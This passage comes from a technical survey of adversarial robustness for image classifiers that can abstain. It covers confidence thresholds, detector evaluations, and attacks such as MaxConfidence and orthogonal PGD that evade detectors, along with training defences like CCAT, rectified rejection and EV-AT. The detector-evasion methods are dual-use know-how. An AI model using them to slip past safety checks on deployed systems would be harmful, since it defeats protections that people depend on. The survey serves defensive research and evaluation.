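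Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, extend this to several layers. Their reasoning is that even a small perturbation can make an image's last-layer features look just like those of the wrong class, while earlier layers may still look abnormal. They train a separate classifier on the features of each of three layers, and a fourth that combines the outputs of those three into a score s_k for each of the c classes. All four are support vector machines of a type whose scores fall as an image moves away from the training examples. Rejection acts as an extra class, numbered 0, with a constant score:

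$$\text{output} = \arg\max_{k=0,\dots,c} s_k(x), \qquad s_0(x) = \theta$$

Sotgiu and colleagues set the rejection threshold θ so that their system rejected 10% of clean images. The system did slightly better under an attack they designed for it than an earlier version that used only the last layer.

### Continuing past the boundary

Consider a picture of a cat, a network with three classes (cat, dog and frog), and a confidence threshold of 0.9:

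| Image | Logits | Label | Confidence | Energy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (4, 1, 0) | cat | 0.94 | −4.07 | accepted |
| Attack stops just past the boundary | (3.0, 3.1, 0) | dog | 0.51 | −3.77 | rejected |
| Attack continues | (1, 6, 0) | dog | 0.99 | −6.01 | accepted |

The threshold catches an attack that stops as soon as the label changes. If the attacker continues in the same direction, the wrong label gets a higher confidence than the right one had on the clean image. Using energy instead doesn't help, because it also rates the image from the longer attack as more familiar than either the clean image or the one from the shorter attack.

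The confidence setting in the attack by Carlini and Wagner controls how far past the boundary it goes. For a target class t, the attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a multiple of

$$\ell(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\ne t} z_i - z_t,\; -m\right)$$

This loss stops falling once the target leads every other class by m, so the attack can then focus on shrinking the perturbation. With m = 0, the loss stops falling at the decision boundary. With C classes, a lead of m guarantees a confidence of at least 1/(1 + (C − 1)e^{−m}), so for ten classes a lead of 4.4 is enough to pass a threshold of 0.9, and 6.8 is enough for 0.99. The stricter threshold requires the attacker to increase the lead by another 2.4 logits, but it may reject many more clean images. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found in practice that confidence in the wrong class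 was low with m = 0 and could reach almost 100% at higher values.

The threshold makes the attack harder. In the example, the attacker must close a gap of 3 to reach the decision boundary, then build a lead of at most 2.9 to pass the 0.9 confidence threshold. If the gap changed in proportion to the perturbation, the attacker would need a perturbation about twice as large. Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 change of only 0.169 to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network, so twice that, about 0.34, would still be well within the usual budget of 0.5.

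A classifier can be highly confident even when an image depicts nothing. According to *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), ordinary networks can be very confident on inputs unlike any they trained on, and attacks that started from images of pure noise fooled such networks completely.

### The MaxConfidence attack

Plain PGD can make a thresholded system look safer than it is. It lowers the probability of the correct label, regardless of how the remaining probability is split among the wrong labels. For example, logits of (0, 5, 5) give the correct label, cat, a probability of only 0.3%. That is an excellent result by PGD's objective, but the highest confidence is 0.50, so the system abstains.

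In 2018, Ian Goodfellow, Yao Qin and David Berthelot proposed the MaxConfidence attack in *Evaluation Methodology for Attacks Against Confidence Thresholding Models*. It runs a separate targeted attack for each wrong class and keeps the image with the most confident wrong label:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x':\,\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{t\ne y}\; p_t(x')$$

Here p_t is the softmax probability of class t. On CIFAR-10 this takes nine targeted attacks per image. According to the *attacks module* documentation of CleverHans, an open-source attack library, the result is optimal for every threshold above 0.5 if the underlying targeted attack is optimal. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the threshold.

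When the rejection threshold is below 0.5, MaxConfidence is no longer guaranteed to find a successful perturbation when one exists. Suppose the image shows a cat and the threshold is 0.3. One perturbation gives "dog" 0.45 and "cat" 0.50, while a second gives "dog" 0.40 and "cat" 0.35. MaxConfidence chooses the first because it gives "dog" the higher score, but the system still answers "cat", whereas the second would have made it answer "dog".

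Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot also proposed judging such systems by a curve instead of a single number. The curve plots the success rate (the share of clean images that the system answers correctly) against the failure rate (the share of attacked images that it answers wrongly) at each confidence threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. One set of MaxConfidence images is enough to draw the curve for all thresholds above 0.5, and a designer can then choose a point on it.

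The curve also bounds robust accuracy with rejection. If the success rate is 90% and the failure rate is 30%, between 60% and 70% of images get a correct answer when clean and also withstand the attack. The exact figure depends on how many of the images that fail when clean also fail under attack.

Simple defences did well on this test for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, but poorly on CIFAR. Even the MNIST curves depend on the attack used. In *New CleverHans Feature*, Goodfellow (2018) attacked a digit classifier with a budget of 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. A 1,000-step attack found more failures than a 40-step one, and keeping the most confident wrong result from several attacks and restarts found even more.

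### Ten detectors

A designer who distrusts the classifier's confidence can add a separate detector that looks for signs of manipulation. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study covered ten of these from seven papers, including the extra-class detector described earlier. Six did much worse than their designers had believed even when the attacker was unaware of them. Against an attacker who knew the detector, all ten failed. The table gives the average L2 change that a successful attack needed:

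| Detector | What it checks | Images | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | The image, using a second network | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Metzen | Inner layers, using a second network | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Feinman, density | Distance to training images in feature space | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Feinman, dropout | Whether random changes to the network alter the output | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |
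| Feinman, dropout | The same | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

Early detectors seemed promising partly because they were tested on weak attacks. Metzen's detector caught 99% of simple attacks, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of their stronger attacks while flagging 28% of clean images.

Other results came from quirks of the MNIST digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial examples differ from clean images in components that normally hardly vary. On MNIST these components consist mostly of border pixels, which are nearly always black in clean digits and slightly brighter after an attack. An attacker can avoid this difference by leaving the border unchanged, and Carlini and Wagner found no such difference on CIFAR-10.

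Rejecting inputs by feature distance also worked better on some datasets than others. The density score detected ordinary attacks on digits, and evading it took perturbations large enough that people began to notice them. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial example had a higher density score than the original image 80% of the time, so a rule that rejects low scores would usually reject the clean image before the attacked one.

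The dropout detector resisted attack best, and Carlini and Wagner call it the only one of the ten detectors that they did not completely break. It classifies the image about 30 times, switching off a random selection of the network's units each time, and abstains if the probabilities vary too much. Their perturbations on CIFAR-10 were invisible, but the average L2 size of 1.1 is more than twice the budget that most researchers now use, so the detector might keep some robust accuracy within that budget.

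Attackers did not always need the detector's weights. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of Metzen's detector on separate halves of the digit data and attacked one of them, with access to the classifier but not to the other copy. 84% of the examples also evaded the other copy. Raising the attack's confidence setting increased this to 98% but made the perturbation 28% larger.

### Satisfying two aims at once

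For Gong's and Metzen's detectors, Carlini and Wagner merged the attacker's two aims, a wrong label and a silent detector, into one. They treated the classifier and the detector as a single network with an extra class, "adversarial", whose score is

$$G_{N+1}(x) = (z_D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j z_j(x)$$

where N is the number of ordinary classes and z_D is positive when the detector raises an alarm. If the largest logit is 6, an alarm of 0.5 gives the extra class a score of 9, and it wins. An alarm of −0.5 gives it 3, and the ordinary label stands. An existing attack on classifiers then works without modification.

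The same construction failed against the dropout detector, which still caught 60% of the examples. The detector's uncertainty measure uses probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so the gradient was hard to follow. Carlini and Wagner then replaced the uncertainty measure with the ordinary attack loss, summed over several fixed random versions of the network, much as EOT does. If every version gives the target label, the output hardly varies. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

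Many later evaluations used a weighted sum instead. With L as the classifier's loss for the target label and g as the detector's alarm, the attacker minimises

$$L(x') + \lambda\, g(x')$$

Choosing λ is difficult. If it is too large, the attack keeps working against a detector it already evades while the label stays correct. If it is too small, the label changes but the detector still flags the input. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this perturbation waste, since part of a limited budget goes to an aim that the attack has already met. A λ that works near the end of the search may also be wrong at the start, so there may be no single good value.

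Their simplest remedy is selective descent. At each step, the attack follows the gradient of L if the label is not yet the target, and the gradient of g if it is. This can make the attack go back and forth, because a step that helps with the label may set off the alarm, and the next step may undo the change of label. Orthogonal descent removes the part of each step that affects the other aim:

$$\text{step} = \begin{cases}\nabla L - \dfrac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g & \text{if the label is not yet the target}\\[2ex] \nabla g - \dfrac{\nabla g\cdot\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|^2}\,\nabla L & \text{if it is}\end{cases}$$

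For example, in an image with two pixels, ∇L might be (4, 2) and ∇g might be (−1, 1). A small step of −η∇L lowers the loss by 20η but raises the alarm g by 2η. The formula replaces (4, 2) with (3, 3). A step of −η(3, 3) leaves the alarm unchanged and lowers the loss by 18η, so the attack keeps 90% of its progress.

A weighted sum with λ = 1 would give the same step, while one with λ = 10 would make no progress on the label. Orthogonal descent therefore amounts to a weighted sum that recalculates its weight at every step, so it can succeed where no fixed λ would.

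Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four published detectors. Success means that the classifier returns a randomly chosen wrong label and the detector accepts the image. The middle columns are for a budget of 0.01, about 2.5 levels per colour value, with the detector rejecting 5% of clean images. The last column allows 8/255 and lets the detector reject half of all clean images:

| Detector | Best attack by its designers | Selective | Orthogonal | Better of the two at 8/255, half of clean images rejected |
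|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 98.4% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | not run | 98.8% | 62% |

Honeypot plants patterns in the network during training and then checks for activity that resembles them. Dense Layer Analysis examines the network's inner layers, Sensitivity Inconsistency compares the classifier with a second one that receives a transformed image, and steganalysis checks differences between neighbouring pixels. At 8/255 and a false rejection rate of 5%, the better attack succeeded every time against all four. Most attacks still got through when the thresholds were strict enough to reject half of the ordinary images.

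The evidence for the projection itself is weaker. Bryniarski and colleagues compare their attacks with the designers' own, not with a carefully tuned weighted sum, so some of the gain may come simply from attacking harder. Orthogonal descent also did much worse than selective descent against Dense Layer Analysis at the small budget. This may be partly because, when the two gradients agree, the projection removes progress that would not have hurt either objective. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes training the detector against joint attacks like these. That will probably be difficult, since Tramèr argues that detection is nearly as hard as correct classification.

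### Detectors that stall the attack

Distance-based scores can also mask gradients. In the density score, each training image contributes exp(−d²), where d is the distance in units of σ. Its slope is 0.74 in magnitude at d = 1 but only 0.0007 at d = 3. An attacker starting from an image far from all the training data therefore has almost no gradient to follow toward images the system would accept.

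Sotgiu and colleagues evaluated their multi-layer system with an attack designed to avoid the rejection class. It lowered the score of the correct class and raised that of the highest-scoring wrong class. But its steps were proportional to the gradient and it stopped when its objective hardly changed, so it could stop too early where the objective was nearly flat. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, including Sotgiu, checked the original evaluation on 100 images and found that the attack had not converged on any of them. On a sample of ten images, it failed even with no limit on the perturbation, which Athalye and colleagues list as a sign of masked gradients.

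An attack with more steps and an objective that avoided the rejection class cut robust accuracy from 75% to 3%. One standard attack in AutoAttack lowered it to 2% without any adaptation, while another left it at 20%. Pintor and colleagues found the same problem in a detector by Yu and colleagues. Rescaling the detector's tiny gradients to a normal size and doubling the attack steps to 100 cut robust accuracy from 77% to 1%.

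### Why calibration on clean images doesn't help

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.9:

$$\Pr\big(f(x)=y \mid \kappa(x)=p\big) = p$$

Designers often correct an overconfident network by dividing all its logits by a constant chosen on clean data. With a constant of 2, confidence falls from 0.94 to 0.74 on the clean cat image above and from 0.99 to 0.88 on the attacked one. The attacked image still scores higher, so any threshold that accepts the clean image also accepts the attacked one.

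Better calibration would not prevent confident errors under attack, because calibration is defined as an average over images from one source. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network gives 1,000 clean photographs a confidence of 0.99. About ten of its labels are wrong. If an attacker can find a small change to each photograph that produces a wrong label with the same confidence, all 1,000 labels can be made wrong. The network is still perfectly calibrated on clean images, where such changes almost never occur by chance. Chow's rule, which rejects an input when the highest class probability is below a threshold, fails for the same reason.

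*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured how attacks affect abstention in models that answer questions about images. The abstention rule used the model's internal state, with a threshold set on clean data to accept 10% of wrong answers. Under attack, the accepted answers became less accurate at each of three thresholds, and in seven or eight of twelve test settings they were less accurate than the full set of answers. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 0.30 on clean images to 0.80 under attack. Some of that rise comes from the model making more mistakes, but a useful confidence score would have placed those mistakes below the threshold.

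An attacker can also corrupt a classifier's confidence scores without changing its predicted labels, as *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* demonstrates, so unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the scores are still reliable. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't make a confidence threshold much more useful either. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) reports that fewer attacks succeed against adversarially trained networks, but the successful ones generally receive high confidence. It proposes training the network to assign low confidence to attacked inputs instead.

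## Training a classifier so that attacked inputs are rejected

An ordinary network never trains on attacked images, so its training never penalizes it for labelling them confidently. Adversarial training includes such images but requires the correct label for each, which the network often can't produce. A designer can instead attack the network during training and treat abstention on an attacked image as an acceptable answer.

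### Learning where to abstain

Laidlaw and Feizi did this with CARL (combined abstention robustness learning), which gives the network an extra "abstain" class. Its aim is to minimise the weighted total of natural and adversarial error that they also use for evaluation:

$$\Pr[f(x)\ne y] \;+\; \lambda\,\Pr\big[\exists\,\hat{x}:\ d(x,\hat{x})\le\varepsilon,\ f(\hat{x})\notin\{y,\bot\}\big]$$

Error counts like these have no useful gradient, so training uses smooth losses instead. ATRO (adversarial training with a rejection option, 2020) trains a rejection function alongside the classifier. Both methods use margin losses, which penalise a score until it is on the right side of the boundary by a set amount.

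In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested ATRO and CARL on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. They set each threshold to reject at most 5% of correctly classified images, then measured accuracy on the images each classifier accepted. Under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255, accuracy was 36.04% for ATRO and 51.67% for CARL, but 57.30% for an ordinary adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold. These attacks targeted only the predicted label, and attacks that also targeted the rejection rule could lower all three figures.

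Most of that 57.30% comes from adversarial training. In a similar test with ten PGD steps, accuracy was 53.58% without rejection and 57.23% with the threshold. These figures imply that the threshold removed only about 18% of the wrong answers.

### Making confidence fall with distance

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT) keeps the plain confidence threshold but changes how the network is trained. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to assign high confidence to the correct label up to the edge of the perturbation budget. It doesn't train on larger perturbations, so attacks just outside the budget often succeed. CCAT trains the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows, with the aim of keeping confidence low beyond the budget too.

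For half of each training batch, CCAT searches for the perturbation δ that gives any wrong class the highest probability. It then trains the network towards a mixture of the correct label and equal probabilities for all K classes:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda(\delta)\,\text{onehot}(y) + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta)=\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

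Here onehot(y) puts all the probability on the correct class. With ten classes, the target for the correct class is 1 on a clean image, 0.41 at a tenth of the budget and 0.10 at half the budget, where the network should be almost completely uncertain. The other half of the batch consists of clean images with ordinary labels.

CCAT should also help accuracy on clean images. Suppose two images with different labels lie exactly ε apart. Adversarial training trains the network towards both labels at both points, so it must misclassify one of the images. CCAT's target at distance ε is uniform, so the network can still learn both clean labels.

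The evaluation used seven attacks, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps, and most of them maximised confidence in a wrong class. The threshold τ rejected at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. With c(x) as the network's confidence, the robust error is

$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_n \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\;c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_n+\delta)\ne y_n\}}{\sum_n \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau\}}$$

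This error is calculated over images that have at least one version within the budget that passes the threshold. It is the fraction of those images for which such a version gets a wrong label. The table gives this error on CIFAR-10. All three networks trained on L∞ changes of about 0.03 and could reject inputs. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that rewards similar predictions on clean and attacked images. The TRADES network had about ten times as many weights as CCAT's.

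| Attack and budget | Adversarial training | TRADES | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 13.2% | 6.7% |
| L∞, 0.03 | 62.7% | 43.5% | 68.4% |
| L∞, 0.06 | 93.7% | 81.0% | 92.4% |
| L2, 2 | 98.4% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| L1 (sum of all changes), 24 | 98.4% | 96.9% | 58.8% |
| L0, 10 | 74.4% | 36.9% | 23.0% |

CCAT had the lowest error on clean images and under attacks with norms not used in training. It also rejected every image made by attacking random noise, whereas the adversarially trained network accepted 75% of them. But it did worse than ordinary adversarial training against the attack used to train both, and doubling the L∞ budget defeated it almost completely.

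CCAT's reported error of 52.2% under L2 attacks is also too low to be correct. Changing each of an image's 3,072 colour values by up to 0.03 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of at most 1.66, so an attacker with an L2 budget of 2 can use every perturbation available to the L∞ attacker. CCAT accepts and correctly labels about 89% of clean images, so its 68.4% error under L∞ attacks means wrong answers on at least 61% of all images. The true error at the L2 budget must therefore be at least 61%, so the L2 attacks missed perturbations that the L∞ attacks had found.

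The same problem appears on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the errors were 39.1% for L∞ and 29.0% for L2 at the same budgets. CCAT was hard to attack even within one norm. On SVHN, the best single L∞ run produced a 23.6% error, while 84 restarts across all attacks combined produced 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%, so the best single run came close to the combined result.

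### Coupling two confidence scores

Pang and colleagues tried to improve the score itself. They distinguish a network's confidence, which is its probability for the label it predicts, from its true confidence, which is its probability for the correct label. When confidence is above 0.5, true confidence is also above 0.5 if the prediction is right, because the two are equal, and below 0.5 if the prediction is wrong, because the probabilities add up to 1. A system with access to both scores could reject every wrong prediction made with confidence above 0.5.

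True confidence depends on the correct label, which a deployed system doesn't know. The method, called rectified rejection, therefore estimates it. With f_c(x) as the probability of class c and ŷ as the predicted label, a small extra network outputs a correction A(x) between 0 and 1, which gives the rectified confidence

$$\text{R-Con}(x) = f_{\hat{y}}(x)\cdot A(x)$$

Training uses cross-entropy loss to bring the product A(x)f_ŷ(x) close to the true confidence f_y(x). The ideal correction is A*(x) = f_y(x)/f_ŷ(x), which is 1 for a correct prediction and less than 1 for a wrong one. The extra network that computes A(x) shares most of its layers with the classifier, and both train on attacked images.

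The theorem applies to images on which the correction is accurate enough, meaning |A(x) − A*(x)| ≤ ξ/2 for some ξ below 1, and the network's confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ). Rectified confidence (R-Con) is then above 0.5 if the prediction is right and below 0.5 if it is wrong. For example, with ξ = 0.5, the confidence must exceed 0.67. If the confidence is 0.8 and the prediction is right, A is at least 0.75, so R-Con is at least 0.6. If the prediction is wrong at the same confidence, the true confidence is at most 0.2, so A* is at most 0.25, A is at most 0.5 and R-Con is at most 0.4.

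The theorem's guarantee depends mainly on the assumption that the correction stays accurate on the attacked image. An attacker can search for an image that fools the classifier and also makes A(x) wrong, and the theorem does not rule this out. Pang and colleagues argue that learning an accurate correction may be easier than learning a robust classifier. They estimate that ξ = 0.1 is about as hard as a 20-class classification problem, which suggests that 70% to 90% of ordinary CIFAR test images would meet the condition. They acknowledge that guaranteeing it for every perturbation within a budget would require a certified method.

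Their measurements separate the effect of the score from that of the training. Each figure is the accuracy among accepted answers, with the same network, rejection limit and attack as in the CARL and ATRO tests:

| Training | Rejection score | Clean | L∞ 8/255 | L∞ 16/255 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Confidence | 86.52% | 57.30% | 34.77% | 69.10% |
| Adversarial training | Rectified | 86.91% | 58.21% | 35.32% | 70.24% |
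| TRADES | Confidence | 86.07% | 57.62% | 37.55% | 67.88% |
| TRADES | Rectified | 86.47% | 58.52% | 38.06% | 68.97% |
| CCAT | Confidence | 92.44% | 51.68% | 45.12% | 67.07% |
| CCAT | Rectified | 94.12% | 53.89% | 48.02% | 67.98% |

Adding rectified rejection gained only about one point for the first two kinds of training and up to three for CCAT. The choice of training method mattered much more. CCAT's lead at 16/255 fits its aim of rejecting larger perturbations, but PGD is a weak test for it. When Pang and colleagues used an attack that tries every wrong class separately, CCAT with a confidence threshold fell from 51.68% to 34.21% at 8/255, while TRADES fell only from 57.62% to 53.69%.

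They also attacked rectified rejection directly, using five objectives that each combined a wrong label with a high rectified score, with 500 steps and ten restarts. They report that rectified rejection still did better than the baselines. In another test, they searched for the smallest L2 change that would defeat each system. Fooling the classifier alone required a change of 0.87, and fooling both the classifier and the rectified score required 3.28. With an energy-based detector, the figures were 0.85 and 2.42. But the attacked image had to score above the median training image, and a threshold that high would reject about half of the training images. A threshold with a tolerable false rejection rate would be easier for an attacked image to pass.

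### Requiring answers to small perturbations

CARL and CCAT can abstain on any attacked image without penalty, however small the change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can hide a tendency to reject images that have barely changed. On handwritten digits with a perturbation budget of 0.4, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with rejection of 75.50%. Yet for 99.30% of the images, a change of no more than 0.02 could make it abstain. This is unsurprising because CCAT's training target falls steeply even for very small perturbations.

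Chen and colleagues therefore charge for abstention according to the size r of the perturbation. The cost ℓ(r) never rises with r. One version charges 1 up to a chosen size and nothing after it, and another falls steadily as (1 − r/ε)^t. The attacker picks whichever perturbation causes the larger loss:

$$L_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x})\le\varepsilon}\max\Big(\mathbf{1}\{f(\hat{x})\notin\{y,\bot\}\},\;\mathbf{1}\{f(\hat{x})=\bot\}\,\ell(d(x,\hat{x}))\Big)\right]$$

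The right penalty for abstaining depends on the application, so they recommend reporting a curve s(α), the share of images for which some perturbation within ε causes a wrong label or some perturbation within αε causes the system to abstain. The curve equals Tramèr's robust risk with detection at α = 0 and ordinary robust error at α = 1. If the penalty falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the perturbation size grows from 0 to ε, the total loss is the average height of the curve.

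For CCAT on digits, s(0) is 24.5%, and s is at least 99.3% from α = 0.05 (0.02/0.4) onwards. With this penalty, the average is therefore at least 95.6%, even though the system seemed to withstand about three-quarters of attacks when judged by s(0) alone.

Chen and colleagues also prove, for two classes, that a suitable classifier can meet the stricter demand. For example, the system might have to answer correctly for changes up to 2/255, and either answer correctly or abstain for changes from there to 8/255. It can do this with an ordinary classifier that gives the correct label for every change up to 5/255, by abstaining whenever some image within 3/255 of the input gets a different label. If the input was changed by at most 2/255, every image within 3/255 of it is within 5/255 of the original, so all of them get the correct label and the system answers correctly. If the input was changed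 by up to 8/255, some image within 3/255 of it is still within 5/255 of the original. That image gets the correct label, so if the input gets a wrong one, the labels differ and the system abstains.

The hard parts are finding a classifier that is robust to 5/255 and checking all images within 3/255 of an input. This analysis inspired Chen and colleagues' practical method, CPR (adversarial training with consistent prediction-based rejection), which can be combined with standard adversarial training, including TRADES. They report that CPR lowered the total robust loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods, under adaptive attacks and for several rejection costs.

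### More robust networks that rank their errors worse

A confidence threshold works only if wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested whether adversarial training preserves this ranking. They compared six existing methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using the same networks, training budgets, attacks and four kinds of image augmentation (random changes to the training images). They trained each combination three times.

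To compare methods without fixing a threshold, they use areas under risk-coverage curves. With R(φ) as the selective risk at coverage φ, the two main measures are

$$\mathrm{AURC}=\int_0^1 R(\phi)\,d\phi, \qquad \mathrm{AUGRC}=\int_0^1 \phi\,R(\phi)\,d\phi$$

Lower is better for both AURC and AUGRC. AURC averages the error rate among the answers, whereas AUGRC averages the share of all inputs that get a wrong answer. If the most confident answer is wrong, R starts at 100%, but φR starts close to zero. AUGRC is therefore less sensitive to a few very confident mistakes, and Sournac and colleagues use it as their main measure.

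AUGRC depends on both the number of errors and their ranking. Let e be the error rate without abstention, and let AUROC be the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Then

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = \frac{e^2}{2} + (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,e(1-e)$$

The first term would remain even if the ranking were perfect. The table gives CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255 for a large network trained on images with a random square masked. AWP perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. IKL-AT uses a modified measure of the difference between clean and attacked predictions, and EV-AT is Sournac and colleagues' own method.

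| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.07% | 97.14% | 15.30% | 12.20% |
| TRADES with AWP | 56.39% | 93.23% | 14.68% | 11.17% |
| IKL-AT | 55.85% | 90.30% | 16.86% | 12.14% |
| EV-AT | 56.49% | 96.12% | 13.16% | 10.42% |

Under attack, IKL-AT was almost four points more accurate than ordinary adversarial training, but its confidence scores were so much worse at ranking errors below correct predictions that its AUGRC was nearly the same and its AURC was higher (lower is better for both). If IKL-AT had ranked its errors as well as ordinary adversarial training did, its AUGRC would have been about 10.5%. On clean images, its AUGRC was 4.73%, compared with 3.09% for ordinary adversarial training. A designer who chose IKL-AT for its robust accuracy alone would therefore lose most of the benefit once the system could abstain.

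These results probably overstate how well abstention works under attack. AutoAttack returns the original clean image when it fails, as Pang and colleagues note, so the correct answers come from clean images and the wrong ones from attacked images. This makes them easier to tell apart than if every image had been perturbed. For IKL-AT, AUGRC rose from 12.14% under AutoAttack to 14.06% under 100 steps of PGD, even though PGD causes fewer errors, so the ranking must have been worse. Even under AutoAttack, three of the existing methods could answer only 18% to 26% of images while keeping at most 5% of their answers wrong.

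EV-AT (evidential adversarial training) makes the network output an amount of evidence for each class instead of ordinary scores. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters α_c of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible different sets of class probabilities are. The system uses the average probabilities and abstains when their entropy is too high:

$$\bar{\pi}_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_k\alpha_k}, \qquad u(x) = -\sum_c \bar{\pi}_c\log\bar{\pi}_c$$

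With three classes, evidence of (7, 0, 0) gives α = (8, 1, 1), probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and an entropy of 0.64. With no evidence, all probabilities are equal and the entropy is 1.10, the maximum.

During training, PGD looks for the perturbation that most changes log α, and the network then learns to reduce that change while fitting the labels of clean images:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{EV}}(\alpha,y) + \beta\,D\big(\log\alpha(x),\,\log\alpha(\hat{x})\big)$$

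If an attack changes no component of log α by more than 0.1, no average probability can change by more than a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22. The entropy also changes little, so the decision to accept or abstain can change only for inputs whose entropy is already near the threshold. Training encourages this stability but does not guarantee it for new images.

EV-AT had an accuracy of 71.84% and an AUGRC of 6.52%, averaged over clean and attacked images and all four kinds of augmentation. The best existing method, TRADES with AWP, had 70.29% and 7.68%. EV-AT's advantage comes mainly from its training rather than its rejection score. When every method used entropy as its score, EV-AT still had the lowest average AUGRC over clean images and 100-step PGD, at 7.99% against 8.49% for TRADES with AWP.

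AWP was also important. In a separate comparison, removing it from EV-AT lowered average accuracy from 71.51% to 68.46% and raised AUGRC from 6.67% to 8.21%. The special attack on log α mattered less, since training with an ordinary attack instead gave an AUGRC of 6.38%. AutoAttack and PGD aim for a wrong label, not low entropy, so these results do not show how EV-AT would perform against an attacker who targets its rejection rule.

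### A second network that checks the first

All the methods above change the classifier, which can lower its accuracy on clean images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave it unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. If the classifier predicts ŷ and the verifier gives that label a probability of g_ŷ(x), the system abstains when

$$1-g_{\hat{y}}(x) \ge \tau_{\hat{y}}$$

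Each class has its own threshold τ, set to reject about 5% of the clean images given that label. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and trains on images that a seven-step PGD attack has made difficult for both networks. For a wrong target class r, the attack minimises

$$\ell(f(\hat{x}),r) - \ell(g(\hat{x}),y) + 0.05\,G(\hat{x},r)$$

where ℓ is cross-entropy loss. The first term pushes the classifier towards r, and the second pushes the verifier away from the correct label y. The last term, G, measures how far the classifier's inner activity is from a "signature", a pattern typical of clean images of class r. Including it makes the attacked image resemble class r inside the network as well. The verifier then learns to give the correct label to these images while staying close to the original classifier on clean ones. The signatures play no part after training.

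On CIFAR-10, the classifier was 92.98% accurate and the system rejected 5.55% of clean images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far then attacked the classifier and the verifier together with 80 steps of PGD, keeping 1,000 images that the classifier assigned to the attacker's chosen class. They also attacked four simpler detectors, each through its own score. The table gives the share of these successful attacks that each system accepted:

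| System and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, L∞ 8/255 | 99.37% | 97.17% | 99.90% |
| Energy, L∞ 8/255 | 99.27% | 97.00% | 99.93% |
| Mahalanobis distance, L∞ 8/255 | 100% | 96.97% | 99.70% |
| Classifier trained on inner activity, L∞ 8/255 | 98.00% | 98.60% | 100% |
| Verifier, L∞ 8/255 | 57.23% | 56.90% | 51.30% |
| Verifier, L2 3.0 | 95.63% | 94.53% | 37.60% |

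Two other L∞ attacks, absent from the verifier's training, gave almost the same results as PGD. The L2 attack was also new to the verifier, but its much greater success on CIFAR-10 and SVHN may be due as much to its larger budget as to its novelty. On 32 by 32 pixel images, an L2 budget of 3.0 includes every L∞ change of up to 8/255, since those changes have an L2 norm of at most 1.74. STL-10 images are larger, at 96 by 96 pixels in their original form, so the same L2 budget allows less change per pixel, which would explain why the attack was less successful on them.

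Adversarial training accounts for nearly all of the verifier's lead over the simpler detectors. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, removing it raised the share of accepted attacks from 53.80% to 99.80%. The simpler detectors used a classifier with no adversarial training, so comparing them with the verifier provides little evidence about the rejection rule itself. The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but raised the share of PGD attacks it accepted from 51.07% to 57.23%.

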